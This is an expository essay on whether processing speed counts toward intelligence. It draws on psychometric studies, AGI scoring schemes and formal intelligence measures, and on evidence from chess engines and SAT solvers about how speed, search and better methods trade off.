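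Inspection time is how long someone needs to see a simple figure to judge it reliably, for example to tell which of two lines is longer. People can take as long as they like to answer, so the speed of their movements doesn't affect the result. Grudnik and Kranzler (2001) combined results from over 4,100 people in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between intelligence and inspection time* and found a correlation of about −0.30 between the two, or −0.51 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of ability.

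These correlations are substantial, but they don't show that speed causes ability. In *Faster, but Not Smarter*, Schubert and colleagues (2018) tested this directly by giving participants nicotine or a placebo in a double-blind experiment. Nicotine sped up information processing but did not improve scores on an intelligence test. One explanation for the correlations is that some other property of the brain makes certain people both quick and clever. The experiment is the closest human equivalent to running the same mind on a faster chip, and it favours the resource view. However, a drug produces a small, temporary change, and someone who thinks a little faster throughout childhood might learn more as a result.

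*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner and colleagues, 2023) studied 650 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, and found that people with higher intelligence scores took longer to solve difficult problems. The researchers also simulated each participant's brain network. In the simulations, less synchrony between brain regions made the decision circuits decide too early, while more synchrony gave them time to combine the evidence. So a good solver may be quick at simple steps but take more steps on a hard problem. Long solution times could also partly reflect persistence, since people who guess or give up finish early.

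Even a strong correlation between speed and intelligence in people would be weak evidence about machines. People have brains of broadly the same design, so whatever makes one brain quicker may also make it better in other ways. But an engineer can run the same model on two chips and change only the speed. Across different models, the correlation could even be negative, because larger models usually know more and, on the same hardware, take longer to produce each token.

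Two studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. This is a correlation with how much computation was done, not how fast. If psychologists had based their factor analysis on language models instead of people, they might well have found a domain for training compute and none for reaction time.

*Universal Intelligence* points out a wider problem with giving human tests to machines, which is that the tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written for that kind of question. Memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, but they turned out to be trivial for machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) also rejects chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence because they are too specific.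 The number facility test is also too specific, and so easy for machines that a pocket calculator would pass it.

### How much should speed count?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and cover the major areas of human cognition, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting all ten scores because the total could mislead. For example, a system that can't store any new memories could still score 90%. This is a sensible defence of the test as a profile of abilities, but it doesn't really explain why speed should count as much as reasoning.

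Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that speed shouldn't get a tenth of the marks. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a fast one that forgets everything cannot build on experience. Reynolds regards general intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together, and asks of each ability how much other abilities depend on it, how much damage its loss would do, and how much improving it would stabilize the whole system. For processing speed, Reynolds suggests that the answers might be "not much", "a moderate amount" and "not much".

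To turn this into weights, Reynolds combines two numbers for each ability, each scaled so that the ten domains add up to one:

weight = λ × (correlation with g in people) + (1 − λ) × (importance to other abilities)

λ is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data get more than half the weight. In people, speed is usually less closely related to g than reasoning is. Reynolds's illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, and 6% for speed.

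These illustrative weights raise GPT-4's published score from 27 to about 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to about 64. Reynolds's main complaint is that equal weighting scores systems without long-term memory too generously, yet these weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a system with no storage loses less than before. This doesn't undermine the argument about speed, but it shows how hard it is to derive weights for machines from human correlations. Reynolds proposes replacing the weights once experimenters have measured what happens when they weaken or strengthen each ability in an AI system.

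Fourati objects to averaging itself, because an average lets a strength in one domain make up for a complete failure in another. The alternative is a family of averages controlled by a number p:

AGIₚ = (the mean of all the scores, each raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two scores of 90 and 10, these come to 50, 30 and 18. The lower p is, the more a weak score drags down the result. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The starting figure for GPT-5 is a point above the published total.)

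The new figures depend heavily on how the calculation treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. With a floor of 0.001, it would be about 31%, and neither figure is obviously the right one.

This approach makes it matter more whether speed belongs on the list. Raising GPT-5's Speed score from 3 to 10 would add seven points to the ordinary average but only about two to the geometric mean, because GPT-5's missing memory keeps that mean low. A slowed-down emulation of a brilliant physicist might get no marks for speed but full marks in the other nine domains, assuming those tests are untimed. Its ordinary average would be 90%, its geometric mean 25%, and its harmonic mean practically zero. If speed is only a resource, the two lower scores are absurd, because the machine could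 still do brilliant physics given enough time.

### A definition without a clock

The formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* avoids choosing domains at all. It scores an agent on every environment that a computer could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
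- **μ** is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a program could compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
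- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.

None of these terms refers to how long the agent takes to compute. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as necessary. A reward on the fifth turn is worth the same whether the agent reached that turn after a microsecond or a century. If two machines run the same program at different speeds, they implement the same rule π, so every V and the total are the same. Under this formula, the answer to Hutter's question about two programs with identical outputs is therefore no. AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it at any speed.

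Extra computation can still raise the score by changing what the agent does. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a playground slide, where an agent that rests at the bottom gets a small reward each turn. An agent that climbs gets nothing that turn but a much bigger reward on the next, when it slides down. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, apart from the occasional random move, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and it makes the agent a different policy (π) with a higher expected total reward (V).

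The formula also rewards learning in few turns, a kind of quickness that has nothing to do with hardware. The total reward in each environment is limited, so an agent that needs many turns to work out the rules may miss much of it. Legg and Hutter call an agent that learns from few observations "data efficient".

K is impossible to compute exactly, so Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, suggest replacing it with something more practical, such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. They reason that a short program that runs for a very long time isn't really simple. But Kt would count only the environment's running time, so the agent's time is still unlimited.

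The more recent *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) also ignores time. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description, which is meant to reward general rules over stored answers. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers has to grow as the numbers get longer, so its score stays roughly constant, whereas the score of a short addition program keeps rising because the program works for numbers of any length. The circuit would normally be faster on numbers that fit it and would do very well on the number facility test, but by Choi's definition it doesn't know how to add.

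### Putting the clock back

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) criticise Legg and Hutter for leaving out physical time. They ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result, and how anyone could give a test without limiting its duration. They propose an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and which gives a better estimate the longer it runs. It is meant to work for people, animals and machines at any level of ability and on any timescale, so it adjusts the difficulty of the environments to the examinee's performance. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) adds that the speed of interaction adapts too.

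Rewards in Legg and Hutter's measure are never negative, so if it were simply given a deadline, an agent that acted at random but very fast could collect more reward than a careful one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1, choose environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average, and use the average reward per action instead of the total, so that acting faster does not in itself raise an agent's score.

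Being fast can still help an agent that learns. Suppose an agent needs 50 actions to discover a pattern, averages zero until then and earns 1 for every action afterwards. At one action a second, it averages 0.17 over a one-minute test. A copy that is ten times faster takes 600 actions in that minute and averages 0.92. If the test lasts ten minutes, the averages are 0.92 and 0.99. A random agent averages about zero at any speed. The faster learner scores higher because it has seen more of the environment, and most of its advantage disappears when both have more time.

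*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a Spanish-language study of an early version of the test, predicts the same pattern. With more physical time, an agent can start with quick random moves to gather observations and then use what it has learned. Scores should therefore rise with the time allowed and fall as environments become more complex. An examiner also has to balance the number of environments against the time given to each, because many agents will miss an environment's pattern if they get only a few turns.

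Hernández-Orallo and Dowe only partly committed to counting time. They define four tests, only two of which include physical time. *On the universality of cognitive tests* concludes that the prototype could be given to different kinds of agent but "does not measure intelligence properly". That failure can't fairly be blamed on timing alone, but the test is not good evidence that counting time gives a better measure.

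Other researchers have included the agent's resources in the formula in different ways. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that favours agents that use fewer resources. It recommends units of time that don't depend on the hardware, such as the number of processor instructions. This penalises the agent for the amount of computation it does, so running the same instructions on a faster chip doesn't change its score.

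Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, instead scores the algorithm and hardware together on a set of tasks within a fixed period. Suppose the set has 100 equally weighted tasks, and one machine completes them all in an hour while another, running the same algorithm, completes 50. By this measure, the second machine is half as intelligent as the first if the period is one hour, but equally intelligent if it is two. This is a good way to compare machines for a particular job, but the score is hard to regard as a property of the machine because it changes with the deadline.

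### Learning from less

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but measures it relative to experience. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice.

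Chollet's definition differs most clearly from the anytime test for a machine that practises very fast. Suppose one system learns a game from ten examples, and another reaches the same standard after playing ten million games overnight. The second system's speed helps it in a timed test, because it can fit the ten million games into one night. Those games count against it under Chollet's definition, and finishing them in a minute would not make it more intelligent. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency a definition could include, but leaves them out of the main formula.

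Chollet's definition disagrees sharply with *A Definition of AGI* on knowledge tasks. A model that remembers millions of facts gets high marks for General Knowledge, but on Chollet's view those facts mostly reflect how much it has read. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares these and other definitions of AGI and concludes that they measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. A high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles shows that a model can solve unfamiliar problems from a few examples, but the score alone doesn't show how efficiently the model learned to do so, because the developer may have used a great deal of training and computation.

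## Chess programs: searching more positions or judging them better

Chess is an unusually well-documented case of how speed, quantity of computation and method affect performance on one task, though it may be too specific to measure machine intelligence, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued. Two programs can play thousands of games against each other, and an experimenter can slow one down, give it more time or change how it judges positions while keeping everything else the same.

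Chess players and programmers express strength as an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result between them, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated d points above the opponent should score, on average:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predictions. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that the system also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, also warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

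### Search and evaluation

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move ahead (a move by one side) means considering about 35 positions. Looking two half-moves ahead means considering 35², or 1,225, four means 1.5 million and six means 1.8 billion. No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, so a program stops somewhere and estimates who is winning. Traditional programs do this by adding up weighted features that people chose. If White is a knight ahead, worth three pawns, but has an exposed king, worth minus 1.2, the position scores 1.8. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

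A chess program can skip most of the positions. Suppose it has found a move for White that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, whatever the other 34 replies lead to, so the program ignores them. Programmers call this alpha-beta search. If the program looks at the best moves first, it can search four half-moves ahead by examining about 2,450 positions instead of 1.5 million, and it gets the same answer.

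Extra speed increases search depth slowly, because every half-move multiplies the work. In the same time, a machine 100 times faster searches only 1.3 half-moves further without any skipping, or 2.6 further with perfect skipping. Better evaluation reduces the depth a program needs, since a program that can already recognise that a king can't be saved doesn't have to search as far as the checkmate.

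### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) states that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. At those rates, Deep Blue would examine 36 billion positions in three minutes and Kasparov 360.

The match was close, although people often describe it as a victory for brute force. A hundred-million-fold advantage in speed should have made it one-sided. Programmers of the time estimated that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points. A hundred million is nearly 27 doublings, which at that rate would add more than 2,600 points. The extrapolation is far too long to take literally, but it gives some idea of how much Kasparov's judgement made up for his slower search.

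Deep Blue's designers also treated speed as "secondary", though still important, according to Hsu's *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). Each special-purpose chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu thought a new design and a newer manufacturing process could reach about 30 million, but a faster chip seemed too risky in the time left before the match. The designers cared more about fitting everything onto one chip, including evaluation terms for the ideas in chess books and for every known weakness of computer players. In a later account, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credited the win to a combination of the chip, massive parallelism, deeper search of critical lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

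Deep Blue's chips make it hard to separate speed from judgement. In ordinary software, each extra evaluation term slows the search and reduces its depth. Circuits can compute many terms at once, so special hardware let Deep Blue have both a complicated evaluation and a fast search. The 480 chips could in principle have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged a fifth of that, probably in part because it is hard to keep hundreds of processors usefully busy on one search. Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, but IBM improved the evaluation and more than doubled the number of chips before the rematch, so the two matches don't show which change mattered more.

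### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero relied less on searching many positions and more on judging each one well. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random moves. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, the program runs thousands of simulations. Each one favors moves that the network rates as likely, that have done well so far and that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, uses most of its simulations on a few promising lines.

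*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which still used hand-built evaluation. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

ChessBase (2017), reporting the reactions of chess professionals, questioned two of the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, although Stockfish normally varies the time it spends on each. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already examined. At 70 million positions a second, the table would fill almost at once. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, later gave some support to the second objection. An overfull table lowered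 a later version's rating by up to 95 points, while AlphaZero's 64% score in the match corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

DeepMind then ran a longer match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had a 32-gigabyte hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead of about 52 Elo points was half the earlier margin, but over 1,000 games it leaves little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time and searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

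By a rough count, AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did about a hundred times as much arithmetic, so judgement beat computation only if computation is measured in positions rather than operations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. The network applies most of them once for each of the board's 64 squares, so judging one position takes about 3.5 billion operations. At 60,000 positions a second, the rate in the second match, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Stockfish's 44 processor cores could hardly have managed 2 × 10¹² a second, even at ten operations each per clock cycle.

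Whether the hardware was fair depends on how it is measured. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish cannot use. Each of these chips is roughly as fast as an Nvidia Titan V graphics card, which ChessBase compared with a $1,200 consumer model and called "hardly a supercomputer". The second match was probably reasonable in terms of equipment price, but very lopsided in operations per second.

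Neither comparison includes training. DeepMind ran 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours, or about 45,000 chip-hours, to generate AlphaZero's practice games. A three-hour match game on four TPUs uses 12 chip-hours, so generating the practice games took as much chip time as about 3,750 match games.

### After AlphaZero

Stockfish's developers adopted learned evaluation while keeping fast search. In 2020 they added a small neural network designed so that a move changes only a few of its inputs, which lets the program update the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, dropped hand-built evaluation altogether. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a slower network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. The slower network is needed only to produce the training data,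 and Stockfish's faster network approximates its scores during play.

Using a neural network to evaluate positions made the program slower but stronger. On one model of processor, the last version that relied entirely on hand-built evaluation examined 2.3 million positions a second, while a 2023 development version examined about 1.3 million. The first release with a neural network was rated 168 points above its predecessor in the fastest games run by Computer Chess Index (2026) and 90 points above it in the slowest.

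The Stockfish project has also measured how much speed alone affects playing strength. With the shortcut for updating the network switched off, the program judges every position exactly as before but examines 46% fewer per second. *Useful data* reports a loss of 68 points. The loss arises only because the program examines fewer positions in the time allowed. On a single processor with a fixed number of positions per move, Stockfish would choose the same moves at either speed.

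Better judgement has also reduced the value of stored facts. Chess programs can use tables to look up the correct result of any ending with few enough pieces. In very fast games, tables covering up to six pieces were worth about 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, although they were equally accurate in both cases.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search a network could learn in training. They took 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, a job that would have taken a single computer 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

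During play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never looks at the opponent's replies. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network isn't a giant table like Ned Block's. In a test of 10,000 chess puzzles, it solved 95.4%, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in the training data.

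The network's rating in fast online games was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games which the network might have failed to finish, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The second explanation points to a real weakness, because a program that starts afresh every turn can switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers therefore reintroduced a little search by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked at least 99% certain to win.

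Doing without search did not save computation during play. At two operations per parameter for each of 79 input tokens, the network's 30 passes take about 1.3 × 10¹² operations per move. AlphaZero with 400 simulations needs about 1.4 × 10¹² and plays better, with a rating of 2470 to the network's 2299 on the same scale. The work of looking ahead moved into training, which took roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations, as many as playing four billion moves. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer tournaments.

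One comparison changes only how Stockfish searches. When it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, its rating is 2711. When it spends 1.5 seconds on the whole position, which is about the same total time, its rating is 2935, or 224 points higher on the same hardware. The single search can abandon bad moves early and spend the time on good ones.

Ruoss and colleagues also rated two other systems with and without search, which shows how judgement and search combine.

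| | Network's first choice of move | With 400 simulations | Gain from search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| **Gain from Leela's network** | **515** | **388** | |

Adding search to AlphaZero gains 693 points, and switching to Leela's network gains 515. These sum to 1,208, but the strongest system is 1,081 points above the weakest. The gains mostly add, but they overlap because search corrects some of the mistakes that a better network would not have made.

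Later networks improved on the same idea. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same data and model sizes with a better training objective, and closed the gap with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search on puzzles. In full games, Ruoss and colleagues' final network, which uses the same objective, is still 171 points behind. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team designed a network specifically for chess that, without any search, recognises a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Fortresses are a good test of judgement because looking a few moves further ahead mostly leads to similar positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in the stricter sense of choosing its move in a single pass.

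### Exchanging training for search

Jones measured how training trades off against search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed about one fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

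Whether it is worth training a program more to reduce its computation per move depends on how often it will play. Suppose training takes 10¹⁵ operations and each move takes 1.5 × 10⁹. Ten times the training adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves 1.4 × 10⁹ per move, so it reduces total computation after about 6.4 million moves. Developers of language models face a similar choice between more training and more computation per answer.

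Jones had expected computation during play to achieve much more, since a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. The trade is also limited, because a program that looks at a single position has no search left to give up. Jones varied the search between one position and 512, so it could be cut 15-fold in exchange for more training only a little over twice.

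Within the range where computation still helped, ten times as much training added about 500 points, and a program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. This might mean that a Hex program in effect samples strategies and keeps the best, but Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that ratings also rise regularly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, so at least the smooth scaling is not limited to Hex.

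### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

The computer scientist Monty Newborn suggested the old figure of 100 rating points per doubling of speed. With alpha-beta search, each extra half-move multiplied the work by about 5.5, or two and a half doublings, so searching one half-move deeper should add about 250 points. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had copies of it play each other at different search depths. A copy searching three half-moves ahead scored 4 out of 20 against one searching four, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. The gains were already smaller among the stronger copies.

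The decline is much clearer in modern programs. For Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 added 179, and going from two million to four million added only 79. *Useful data* shows a similar decline for Stockfish. Eight times the thinking time, or three doublings, added about 393 points in ten-second games and 218 in one-minute games, which is 131 and 73 per doubling. AlphaZero's handicap matches imply an even smaller gain. It led by 52 points with full time and was still ahead with a tenth of the time, so more than three doublings added less than 52 points against that opponent.

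The decline is partly real, because a program that already finds nearly all the best moves has little room to improve. It also comes partly from the rating scale, because strong programs mostly draw, and a draw counts the same however close the weaker side came to losing. One contributor to *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion, extrapolated that the program Komodo would eventually draw every game against itself, after which further doublings would add nothing. Testers now often start games from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws. With one minute per game, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones. The programs and the computer are the same in both cases, so a figure such as "70 points per doubling" depends partly on the test used.

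Chess also allows a fairly direct comparison between faster serial work and more parallel work. In *Stockfish 8*, a forum test of 3,000 games, one processor thread with twice the time beat two threads by only about 6 points, while doubling the time added about 90. The gap was larger with eight threads, which gained 179 points in one-minute games, compared with 218 for one thread with eight times as long. Parallel threads waste some effort because they sometimes search positions before the other threads have produced results that would make the work unnecessary. Serial speed therefore helps a little more than the same amount of computation spread across several processors, though most of the benefit comes from the amount of computation.

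### Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

Better programs and faster computers both raise ratings. To separate their contributions, Hippke tested in 2019 how well a modern program would play on older computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down copies of itself and various older programs. Hippke then matched each level of computation to real machines. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level of 2850 on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994. On a similar PC, it examines about 6,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined some 30,000 times as many.

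The simulated old computers had modern amounts of memory, which makes the program look stronger than it would have been on the real machines. Self-play probably makes the slowed-down copies look too weak, because it exaggerates differences in rating. Hippke puts the total advantage of modern methods at two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrinks on the slowest machines, which have time to examine so few positions that no method can do much.

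The reverse experiment is harder. When Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish, it lost all 1,000 games, so the result couldn't show how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running the program. That speed-up gave Stockfish 3 another 189 rating points. This is 30% of the gap between the versions if their ratings come from matches against each other, and 50% if they come from a list that includes other programs. Hippke attributes the remaining 50–70% to better methods.

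Counting doublings of computation gives a figure that doesn't depend on the choice of rating list. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of eight is three, so hardware accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38%, which is within Hippke's range. But all the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the calculation assumes that the factor of 32 would be the same in slower games.

Measurements of later versions suggest that it would not. The Stockfish team said version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, which states the gain from a better method as an equivalent gain in computer speed. The size of this speedup depends on how long the games last.

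| Time for each player | Lead of Stockfish 17 with equal time, balanced openings | Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to catch up |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 108 points | about 6 times |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 72 points | about 16 times |

(The trials stopped at eight times the thinking time, so the 16 is an extrapolation.)

The better method seems to matter less in longer games when its advantage is measured in rating points, but more when it is measured in computation. This is because extra time also adds fewer rating points in longer games, so making up even a smaller gap takes more doublings of computation. Judged by effective compute, method and quantity are not separable here, because the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of computation. The number of positions needed to reach a given depth shows the same trend.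 Stockfish 10 needs about 7 times as many as Stockfish 17 to search to a nominal depth of 20, 21 times as many for depth 30 and 338 times as many for depth 49. These ratios overstate the difference in strength, since the newer program reaches each depth partly by skipping more positions.

Paul Christiano raised a related worry in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post that prompted Hippke's second experiment. Programmers tune a program for the machines they have, so some apparent improvements in method may be adjustments to bigger computers that help little on small ones. Christiano proposed running an old and a new program on both old and new hardware, a design that researchers have also applied to logic solvers. Hippke's chess results cover only parts of this design, but the shrinking advantage on very slow machines is what one would expect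 if Christiano's explanation is right.

Neural networks are the clearest case of a method that needs big computers. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old PC. A network as large as AlphaZero's would do far worse. A common PC in 1997 ran at 300 MHz. At one operation per cycle, it would take about 12 seconds to judge a single position with that network, so it could judge only fifteen in a three-minute turn. Training the network on the same PC would have been infeasible.

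## Logic-problem solvers: old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones

Christiano proposed running old and new chess programs on both old and new computers. Researchers have run this full comparison with programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, unlike a quiz question. A solver with enough time and memory will always get the answer, so a missing fact can't explain a failure.

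### Satisfiability

A satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Suppose a host who might invite Ann, Bob and Cara has three conditions:

1. Ann comes or Bob comes.
2. Ann stays away or Cara comes.
3. Bob stays away or Cara stays away.

Each condition is a clause, and the formula is true only if every clause is true. Of the eight possible guest lists, two meet all three conditions: Ann with Cara, or Bob alone. With 50 possible guests there would be 2⁵⁰ lists, or about 10¹⁵.

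A solver doesn't have to try every list. If it guesses that Ann comes, the second clause forces Cara to come and the third then forces Bob to stay away, so one guess settles all three values. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the opposite. DPLL, the main exact method of the early 1990s, works this way.

Solvers of the late 1990s added clause learning. After reaching a contradiction, they find which guesses caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination. If guests 3 and 17 can't both come, for example, the new clause rules out a quarter of all the lists, whatever the other 48 guests do. Most solvers still use this approach, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

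### The Time Leap experiment

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 with three released between 2016 and 2019. All six solvers ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and on a 2019 computer with 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems from solver competitions held in 2009 and 2012.

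| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The margin is thin, however, and the two sides tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if at least one of a side's three solvers managed it.

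Twenty years of hardware improvements added 27 problems to the old solvers' average but 97 to the new solvers' average. If the gains from hardware and method simply added up, the fourth combination, new solvers on the new computer, would have solved about 121 problems. It solved 191. Counting problems could be misleading, because the set contains more problems of medium difficulty than very easy or very hard ones, but assuming that difficulty follows a bell curve raises the prediction only to about 124. On this evidence, the effects of speed and method are not separable, since the newer methods benefited much more from the faster machine.

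The choice of computer also changes which program is best. Grasp was the strongest of the old solvers on the 1999 computer, but siege overtook it on the 2019 one. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, came last of the new solvers on the old computer and first on the new. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and settings suit modern hardware. If so, Christiano's worry about chess applies here too, and part of the apparent improvement in method is adaptation to bigger computers.

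Some features of the design make hardware look less important than it was. Fichte and colleagues used only sequential solvers, so most of the new computer's processor cores went unused. They also limited every run to 512 megabytes of memory, because few Intel machines had more in about 2002. The design may also favour the new solvers, since developers had long tuned their solvers on this problem set. The set leaves out many recent competition problems because the old computer couldn't have handled them, but new solvers and new hardware together might have had their greatest advantage on those problems.

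Unlike Hippke's chess experiment, this one doesn't show how much extra computation the old programs would need to match the new ones. Fichte and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other problems or solvers. They had no plans to repeat the experiment soon, because they thought an open contest would encourage developers to tune modern solvers for old machines.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

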